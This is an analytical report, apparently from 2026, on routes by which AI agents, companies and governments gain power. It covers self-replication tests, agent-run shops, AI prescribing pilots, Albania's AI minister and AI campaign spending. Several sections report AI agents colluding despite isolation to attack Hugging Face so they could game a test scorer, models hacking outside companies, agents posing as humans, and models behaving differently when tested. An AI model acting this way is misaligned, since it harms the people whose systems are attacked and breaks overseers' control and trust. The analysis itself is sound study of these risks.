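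Andon Labs also worked with Anthropic on *Project Vend*, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad checkout. The model set prices, managed stock and had to avoid bankruptcy. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes for far less than they cost (The Decoder, *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*).

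In the second phase, newer models and better tools made the business profitable, and it expanded to New York and London. Anthropic still saw a wide gap between a capable agent and a completely robust one. For example, the agent was ready to agree to a fixed price for onions to be delivered later, until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trade in onion futures.

These agents had a lot of help. In the simulation, Andon Labs supplied the machine, the starting money and the customers. In the real shops, people did the physical work. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says its staff could, for a fee, restock the seven machines it then had in offices and help with orders. The customers mostly worked at AI companies and may have bought things partly because an AI system was selling them. The trials therefore show that an agent can make money from a small business that people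 have set up for it, but not that it could start one and sell to strangers, or that the profits would cover the cost of running the model.

### Tests of the separate skills

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested the other needs more directly. Its RepliBench, published in April 2025, has 20 families of tasks in four areas:

- obtaining money and other resources
- copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, out of a developer's systems
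- setting up copies on new computers
- keeping those copies running for a long time.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the first five models, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families. With the hardest versions of the tasks, that fell to nine families. The models could rent computers from cloud companies and copy weights that had only simple protection, but they struggled to pass identity checks and keep copies running reliably. The institute concluded that they posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time but were improving fast. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put the best models' success rate on such tests at about 60%, up from 5% in 2023.

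One success in ten attempts is a lenient standard. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 7% of the time has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten (1 − 0.93¹⁰ = 0.52). Failures in a test also have no consequences, whereas a bank that sees nine failed applications might refuse the tenth and warn other banks.

An agent can also score high on separate skills but have a low chance of completing a task that needs all of them. If it has an 80% chance of completing each of four steps, it has only a 41% chance of completing all four in one attempt. Its chance could be higher if it could retry a failed step, or lower if one failure led to its detection.

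The scores could also be too high or too low. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model may score above its actual ability by exploiting a loophole, or below it by acting more cautiously when it recognizes a test.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, between 11 and 13 July the agents compromised some of the systems that run the platform's live service. They also broke into one other service, but many further attempts failed.

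Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, explains that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had found a way to communicate, and 700 of them worked together on the attack. She had previously assumed that a few agents had broken out separately or that one agent had started several others.

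This supports Klein's argument that copies of an AI system can act as a group without anyone having to recruit them. But these agents had a narrow purpose. According to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, the investigators found that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Much of the agents' discussion was about tricking the scorer into passing them on problems they considered impossible.

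The investigators relied on OpenAI for access to its offices and for about $400,000 worth of AI use, but the company did not pay them for the report. They also acknowledged that the AI agents that helped them had much worse judgement than human researchers.

OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the compromise ended. The next day, it linked the activity to Hugging Face, notified the company and began to contain the damage. It announced the incident on 21 July. The delay is worrying even though these agents were only trying to pass a test, because agents trying to keep their access would have had about a week to prepare for removal.

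The AI systems gained access to someone else's computers but did not become independent of OpenAI. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) uses the attack as its main example of AI systems breaking out of a restricted environment and into someone else's, and classes full escape as not having happened yet. The attack may also have made a similar one harder, since Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the development of its most advanced models to strengthen its safeguards.

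Anthropic soon disclosed similar incidents. Earlier in the year, models it was testing had broken into three outside companies, unnoticed at the time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other* (2026). GovTech (2026) reported that one model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company, but stopped when it recognised that the target was real. Anthropic blamed its testing set-up and procedures more than the models' alignment. That explanation fits the model that stopped, but a faulty set-up alone would not explain why a model continued after recognising a real target.

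### Cathedral's agents inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Cathedral, a cybersecurity startup, sent AI agents into Anthropic's systems as part of a programme in which Anthropic pays researchers who find weaknesses. The agents took less than 12 hours to find ways in through business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. They reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and messages on Slack, Anthropic's internal chat service, according to Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*.

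Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited part of its sales, human resources and IT systems, which included business contacts and some basic account records. It said they had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. It also said that Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, so the 12-hour figure leaves out part of the effort.

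Cathedral says the intrusion shows that weaknesses in ordinary business software can endanger even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security, broke some of the programme's rules and did not disclose everything it had done. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) reports Cathedral's reply that it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with good practice in security research.

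Each company had a reason to favor its own account, since Cathedral sells protection against such attacks and Anthropic needs customers to trust it. Alex Stamos, head of information security at another AI company, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for *The Washington Post*. He judged that the researchers had found serious problems, that many companies face the same risk from outside software, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

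Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed repairs, and found no sign that anyone else had used the same weaknesses. Cathedral's agents could read what Anthropic paid people, but nothing suggests that they could make the company hire anyone or change its plans.

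Stolen information can still bring power after access to a computer ends. A criminal could use copied salary records or private messages for blackmail, and a rival could use them to recruit staff. But someone would have to turn the information into money or influence without getting caught.

### Banks, contracts and the law

An agent that earned money would need somewhere to keep it. US banks must collect a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify the customer's identity. An AI system has no date of birth or government identification number of its own. If the customer is a company, banks generally also have to identify the people who own or control it.

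However, *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes an incident in which agents in tests by the UK AI Security Institute created false human identities and used them to try to deceive people. The incident shows that agents may try to pose as humans, but it doesn't show that a bank would accept the false identities. Banks are legally required to check customers' identities, whereas someone who receives a message may not check who sent it.

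Cryptocurrency reduces this obstacle because software can hold a digital wallet without a bank. But an agent will usually have to convert the currency to ordinary money to pay a landlord or an electricity company, and regulated exchanges also check identities.

AI systems also lack legal personality, the status that lets a person or company own property, make contracts and sue. Some American states have excluded AI from personhood by statute, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors. These statutes mostly confirm the existing position, but they make it harder for a court or agency to change it.

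Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly all American states have adopted, software can form a contract that no person has reviewed, and the contract binds the person or company using the software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. An AI agent can therefore buy stock for a shop, but the shop's owner owns the stock and has to pay for it.

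The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argues that a person could form a limited liability company, write rules requiring it to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving it with no human members. The program would then control property through the company. Critics reply that courts would not accept this. Many state laws dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days. No court has settled the question, and such a company would need a bank willing to serve it.

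### What a willing human partner changes

A person who wants to help an agent can remove several of these obstacles with ordinary paperwork. They may believe in the agent's goals, want a share of its income, or not know it is an AI.

| Friction | What a partner can supply | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | A real identity and a bank account | The bank can freeze the account, and the partner can keep the money |
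| No legal personality | A company that owns property and signs contracts | Courts can hold the partner responsible and seize the property |
| Physical work | Deliveries, repairs and meetings in person | The partner can stop working or ask for more money |
| Suppliers who can cut off service | New accounts, or computers the partner owns | Suppliers can close new accounts, and police can seize computers |
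| Discovery and repair | Warnings about an investigation | Owners can still change passwords and fix weaknesses |

A chatbot called Truth Terminal shows how a partnership between an AI system and a person can begin, with the chatbot helping to attract money that its creator, Andy Ayrey, largely controlled. In 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to the chatbot, which posted on the social network X. Its followers then promoted a cryptocurrency that briefly reached a total market value of over $1 billion, and gave the chatbot some of the coins. Ayrey looked after the wallet and could decide what happened to the money.

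One could find out who has power in such a partnership by looking for cases where the agent and the partner want different things. If the partner can ignore the agent and keep the money, the agent is little more than a source of advice. If the agent can quickly replace the partner, or threaten to expose a crime they committed together, it has some power over the partner.

An AI agent's partner may also control it. Cathedral chose its agents' target and would receive any reward. Yildirim also cites reports of a hacker whose campaign targeted more than 1,200 business websites and used AI agents to break into more than 100 of them over several weeks. Someone like this already has a legal identity and can use stolen data long after the agents stop running. Current agents therefore seem much more likely to bring money and access to whoever controls them than to themselves.

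### Keeping what an agent has gained

Evidence that agents could keep resources they gained is much weaker. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents could complete some programming tasks that would take a person weeks. They did much worse when a task required strategic judgement, stealth or modelling an adversary, and an agent would need all three to keep its resources against determined opponents.

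The incidents don't show whether agents could resist eviction, because these agents apparently weren't trying to stay. Cathedral had a reason to report its access, and OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test. The public record also excludes undiscovered intrusions. Detection took more than a week at OpenAI, but at least part of it happened on the same day at Anthropic in October. In the earlier calculation, that difference in detection time could determine whether a group of agents grows or shrinks.

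A useful experiment would let agents rent computers and run a small business for several months, with the consent of everyone involved, while a separate team tried to find the agents and close their accounts. The researchers would record the agents' income, the cost of each new copy and how many copies the team shut down each month. They could repeat the trial with a human partner. If the agents kept replacing accounts faster than the team closed them, that would be much stronger evidence than a high score on RepliBench or one successful intrusion.

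Governments and banks working together would still be harder to defeat than a test team. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026), a former US Army company commander, doubts that online episodes like the Hugging Face attack are steps towards a takeover by force, since most military equipment is offline and needs people to operate it. He argues that a takeover would require a long series of unlikely events, during which the world would become more alert to the danger.

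Cotra worries about a different route. AI companies are handing more and more of their own work to agents, and she thinks a group of agents could eventually control how a company runs and how it develops its next models. Such agents would not need to open a bank account or rent a computer, because the company would pay for everything. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) therefore examined agents at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The main check on agents inside a company is whether staff notice what they are doing and can still take the work back.

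## Decisions and agendas already handed to AI systems

The agents that work inside AI companies have their access because the companies gave it to them. Other people and institutions also choose to hand decisions to AI systems, such as how to word a message to a partner or which acne cream a patient should use. They can usually take those decisions back, at least at first.

### What people hand to a chatbot

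*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations between members of the public and Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that they have false beliefs about it, make value judgements that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values. For example, someone who wants to save a forest might ask a chatbot to write a comment on a plan to clear it, then submit the comment even though it doesn't express what they think.

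A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation could have one of these effects. To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three effects. A conversation could count as severe if, for example, the chatbot confirmed a delusion or the user systematically left moral judgements to it. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, and the researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

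Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three effects, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use.

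Judging from the conversations alone, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of them and acted against their values in 0.018%. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote and later expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users had adopted a distorted belief, but ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values. People seem to notice that they have acted against their values sooner than they notice that a belief is distorted. Training models on such ratings could unintentionally encourage disempowering replies.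 Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training, and found that it did little to encourage or discourage disempowering replies.

The study can't establish lasting effects, because it examined each conversation separately. Someone who asked Claude whether to leave a marriage might have ignored the answer, or might have asked again every day for a year. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of people who leave ratings may also have changed. To find out whether users lose the habit of deciding for themselves, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and randomly assign some of them a chatbot that asks users to make their own value judgements.

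It is also unclear whether anyone gained power from these conversations. When thousands of people each accept a chatbot's opinion of their partner, its developer does not gain any particular outcome. But if the chatbot's answers all leaned the same way on a public question, whoever set that direction could gain power.

### Utah's prescriptions in stages

Institutions can set written terms when they hand decisions to an AI system. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Patients fill out a questionnaire and scan their faces. The system can prescribe only topical treatments, and a clinician handles anything else, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

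Practising medicine normally requires a licence. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax such a rule for a limited time if the agency that regulates the field agrees, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months and covers only the services in the company's proposal. The AI system holds no licence, so Nolla answers for what the system prescribes and cannot disclaim liability for harm that its outputs cause.

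ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes how the physicians' role shrinks:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians must approve each prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every prescription afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect |

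In the first stage, physicians can veto the system's decisions. In the second, they can only correct decisions it has already made, and in the third, physicians never see most of the prescriptions. To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the system and physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

These targets are less demanding than they look. If physicians approved 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could be from about 89% to 98%. If none of 500 patients had a serious adverse event, the true rate of such events could still be as high as 6 in 1,000. That uncertainty may be acceptable for acne creams, but would not be for riskier drugs. Nolla's chief medical adviser already hopes to treat patients from the age of 13 and sees promise in treating urinary tract infections and influenza.

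Sampling can also miss rare faults. If the system wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and ten were faulty, a 10% sample would have about a 35% chance of missing all ten.

Agreement is also weaker evidence if physicians see the AI's choice before making their own. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) cites research in which people relied too heavily on automated advice even though they had the final say. Nolla could test for this by having some physicians write a prescription before they see the system's.

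An earlier Utah pilot offers some evidence of how quickly oversight loosens. In January 2026, the state let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions for 192 drugs. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company kept to its contract. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the AI had to pass complex cases to a physician and that patients and pharmacists could always ask for a human review.

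The AI did not quickly gain more autonomy during the pilot. After about three months, a practitioner still had to authorise every renewal, according to the state's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported that after five months, clinicians had agreed with most of the AI's recommendations. After seven months, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* still described a move to checking only a sample of renewals as planned for later phases.

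The state has been quicker to approve new pilots. In October, it added three, for acne, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that they could eventually run without human review. This time, members of the medical board helped develop Nolla's pilot, possibly because the board had objected to the first handover, which it could not stop.

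### Albania's AI minister

Unlike Utah, Albania gave an AI system a senior title before giving it much to do. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's online portal. Later that year, Prime Minister Edi Rama made it minister for public procurement, the world's first AI minister. He promised it would make government contracts completely free of corruption.

In practice, Diella helped citizens apply for government services and was supposed to start summarising bids for government contracts soon, according to Alfapress' *New York Times*, an account of that newspaper's reporting in January 2026. In August, Rama still planned for it to "eventually" help evaluate bids, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

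By then, prosecutors were investigating the government agency that built Diella. They accuse senior officials there of rigging contracts in favour of a criminal group and taking kickbacks. If Diella ever evaluates bids, the people who set its criteria and maintain its software could decide who wins, and they could take bribes even though an AI system cannot take one for itself.

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the decrees behind Diella's appointment. The court rejected the request in October 2026, partly because the members lacked standing. But it also held that AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers or accountability, as Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026) reports. In its full reasoning, which JavaNews' *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë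 AI* (2026) covered in November, the court called Diella an AI platform, not an official or a constitutional body. The appointment therefore stands, but on the court's reading Diella has no powers of its own.

Albania's less conspicuous plan to give members of parliament AI assistants could matter more. The government expected to have 83 assistants working for individual members by the end of 2026, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. The assistants would brief members on sittings they missed and suggest responses in debates. A member who relies on such a briefing is unlikely to object to an amendment that it leaves out.

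### Choosing what people see

The parliamentary assistants would have agenda power. Ji argues that AI systems often shape a decision before any official makes it, because someone has already turned need into a predicted cost, merit into a score and risk into a probability. Applicants can then ask how to improve their score, but they can seldom challenge whether it measures the right thing.

A program that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care shows how much this choice can matter. It was not told to consider race, and it ranked patients by their predicted medical costs, as a stand-in for how ill they were. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019)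 estimated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Checking how often people overrule an AI system can miss the power it has from choosing which cases they see. Suppose a council housing officer receives 100 applications, an AI system shows her the ten it ranks highest, and she rejects five. She seems to overrule the system half the time, but its ranking settled the other 90 applications without her. The council could find out what she is missing by adding some randomly chosen low-ranked applications to her pile, without marking them, and counting how many she approves.

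Regulators often examine AI systems too late. *The Digital Gorilla* cites a survey of AI rules which found that the rules focus mostly on systems already in use. By then, the people who chose a system's categories and target may have moved on, and other systems may depend on its results.

Chatbots can also affect what voters know without anyone intending it. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, 21% of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) describes a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Of the answers they gave in October about voting logistics, 14% were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten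 for ChatGPT.

Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the ordinary website. Multiplying the two figures would not give the number of misled voters, since the poll asked about candidates and ballot issues while the test covered the practicalities of voting. Some voters will also have checked the answers elsewhere.

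A voter who gets the wrong deadline from a chatbot may lose their chance to vote. If such errors affect both parties' supporters equally, voters lose power without anyone else gaining it. But the errors could tilt an election by accident if chatbots were less accurate about some states or in some languages. A company could also use its chatbot's reach to tilt an election on purpose, although the experiment with a covertly persuasive chatbot found only a small effect per user.

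### From more code to more software

Companies have handed AI systems much of their programming, so it is possible to see how much extra ability reaches the final product. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

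Work that AI speeds up less could explain why releases grow less than code. Before a company releases a program, people have to agree on what it should do, review the code, test it and fix any problems. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the time a release takes, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast. A release then takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77%, of the time it took before, so the company can release about 30% more. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, releases would rise by only 56%.

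*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that the extra code was not simply careless. But the developers knew what management wanted and could have met part of the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Pull requests also come well before a release, so this result is compatible with that of Demirer and colleagues.

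Demand limits how much new software gets used. People have limited time to try new programs, and they won't take twice as many notes because there are twice as many note-taking apps. A firm earns nothing from a program that nobody uses, so producing more code may not bring it more money or influence.

Human reviewers also still decide what goes into the product. As AI writes more code, more of the work waits for their review, and the firm has a growing reason to let AI do the reviewing too. Releases might then catch up with coding, but the firm would also have handed that decision to AI.

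### When delegation is hard to reverse

Taking a decision back from an AI system is difficult once the people who used to make it can no longer make it well. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised experiment, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

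Losing a skill does not always mean losing power. Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. People can also relearn a skill as long as someone can still teach it. The US Naval Academy brought back lessons in celestial navigation in 2015, partly out of concern about attacks on satellite systems. The loss is more serious when people need the skill to check the AI system, as Nolla's physicians do.

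Speed matters most when people cannot undo the result. A weekly review is quick enough for most acne creams, because the patient can stop using them. By contrast, in August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital bought and sold shares for about 45 minutes before staff stopped it. The firm lost more than $400 million and soon had to accept a takeover. Institutions can slow a system down if they plan for it, as stock exchanges now do by automatically pausing trading when a price moves too far too fast.

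The evidence is mixed on how hard it is to stop using a system once an organization relies on it. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, but began hiring people again in 2025 after its chief executive admitted that quality had suffered. Klarna could find new staff because many people can do this work. Britain's Post Office, by contrast, was still using its Horizon accounting system in 2025, more than five years after a court found that errors in it could make money appear to be missing from branches. Horizon is ordinary software, but thousands of branches had come to rely on it.

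Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition can put firms that insist on close human oversight at a disadvantage. Sharma and colleagues expect this pressure to come first from teams of humans and AI, and later from AI systems working alone.

Horizon also shows the harm that can follow when outsiders cannot check a system. Courts convicted more than 900 people who ran post offices, many of them based on its figures. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the accused could not get the records they needed to provide that evidence. The hospital program had a better outcome because researchers could compare its scores with patients' actual health. They then worked with its developer on a version that reduced the bias by 84%. Private conversations with chatbots often have no such check, and the high ratings from people who had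 adopted distorted beliefs suggest that users will not reliably report problems.

Utah's agreement makes reversal easier because permission ends after 12 months unless the state acts, but pressure to renew it could still build. Doctronic says its patients return very often, and if doctors stop offering routine appointments, those patients may have nowhere else to go. The state could guard against this by requiring physicians to treat a small, randomly chosen share of new patients without AI. The physicians would stay in practice, and the state could compare their patients' results with those of the AI system's patients before deciding whether to extend the system's authority.

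## AI companies and governments as holders of AI power

Utah can end Nolla's pilot by letting the agreement expire, because the company needs the state's permission far more than the state needs the company. Governments have less leverage over the companies that build the most capable AI models, because those companies are very rich and ministries and armies want their products.

### What the companies hold

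Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in all, and the first day's trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The company cannot spend that valuation, which can also change quickly. Terrats (2026), in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, reports that the shares fell below $83 within a week.

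By late October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, mostly on data centres, equipment, energy and leases. The Next Web reports this figure, which Bloomberg calculated, in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The spending will give these firms computing capacity that many others have to rent. It also commits them to long-term payments, since some of the leases run for 30 years regardless of demand.

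OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. AI companies also have models that nobody outside them can use. Six OpenAI papers from December present an internal model's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. GeekRadar reports in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) that the main result is proved in Lean.

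80,000 Hours notes that no company earns as much as 1% of the world's GDP. AI companies also operate under laws they did not write, though they have spent heavily to influence future laws.

### What campaign money bought

US law lets groups called super PACs spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy before the midterm elections of November 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another major donor. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

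Leading the Future started with about $100 million. It followed the model of a cryptocurrency group that spent tens of millions in 2024 to punish candidates who opposed the rules it wanted and to support allies in both parties (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) concluded that the industry's groups had failed while the groups that favour AI safety had won big.

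The Democrats also won by a landslide, which may explain most of this. The table sorts the main general-election races in *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) by party and leaves out Leading the Future's safe seats.

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 won | 0 of 3 won |
| Public First | 4 of 4 won | 1 of 5 won |

All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, so a candidate's party predicts the result much better than the source of the money. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First. A researcher would have to compare these candidates with others from the same party in similar districts who got no AI money to separate the effect of the money from that of the landslide.

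Gage counts $44.4 million from groups that want more regulation, compared with $27.9 million from the industry's side. Little of the money went to races where it could have changed the result. Shortly before the vote, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and didn't oppose regulation.

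Public opinion may have mattered more than either network. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and in an NBC exit poll 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' success partly to anxiety about AI. Hashim doubts AI decided many votes outside local races. The ballot measures are better evidence than the poll, because people who call an issue important after voting might have voted the same way without it.

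Campaign money can also influence Congress without winning elections. White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that much of the cryptocurrency groups' leverage in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them. If a senator drops a bill because a super PAC might attack her, the group has agenda power that no election result or vote in Congress will show. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the AI industry's groups less after November. One could check this by asking their staff which AI bills the members shelved before the election and whether they have revived them.

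The result is therefore good evidence that money could not easily rescue an unpopular cause in a bad year for its allies. It is weaker evidence of what the industry could achieve by spending more, since Anthropic's share offering was worth about a thousand times as much as all the AI super PACs spent. The AI companies also disagree with each other. Anthropic may support regulation because it considers AI dangerous or because strict rules would burden its rivals more, and its donations fit both explanations.

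### Could governments come to depend on one company?

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, describes a route to power that needs no elections. Cotra starts from the idea that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. AI systems can already find a huge range of weaknesses in software, so developers need AI to repair them fast enough. Auditors may need AI to detect AI-run fraud, and armies may need it to defend against other armies' AI.

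For now, the leading companies are only a few months apart, and a customer can replace one model with another. But Cotra argues that once AI systems do most AI research, a lead of a few months could become a vast difference in capability.

If the leader is 12 weeks ahead and some measure of capability doubles every 26 weeks, the leader's model scores about 1.4 times as high as its rival's. If automated research cuts the doubling time to two weeks, the same 12-week lead equals six doublings, and the leader's model scores 64 times as high.

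In the second case, the leading company's AI might be the only defense against that same AI, so the police and the army would have to rely on that company. Cotra writes that if the company had trained its models to serve its chief executive, it would be as if foreign double agents ran the government. The company could also keep its best models to itself and use them to develop weapons.

The argument needs several assumptions:

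- Automated research speeds up progress enormously, not just somewhat.
- The leader stays ahead, because rivals can't copy, steal or rediscover its advances in time.
- Weaker AI and ordinary precautions, such as keeping weapons offline, are not enough for defence.
- The government doesn't step in while it still can.

There is some evidence for the first assumption. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, cite METR's estimate that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic doubled in a year, largely because AI sped up the company's own research. In the example, doubling the pace would raise the leader's advantage from 1.4 to 1.9, which is far below 64. The third assumption is the least certain, because even a much better model may not let an attacker reach a machine that has no network connection.

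Governments could try to keep several companies at similar levels of capability, but Cotra points out that a tighter race leaves each company less time for safety work. She is more interested in two other remedies. One would require companies to sell any model they use internally. The other, which resembles Forethought's central proposal, would require them to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and to stop insiders from secretly training them to do otherwise. Outsiders would have to verify both.

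The first remedy would shrink the leader's advantage over its customers, but it conflicts with caution about misuse. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under Cotra's rule, the company would have to stop using such a model internally or sell it before the filters were ready. A company could also comply on paper by charging a price that hardly anyone can pay. The second remedy avoids these problems but is harder to enforce, because inspectors can check a model's price more easily than its loyalties.

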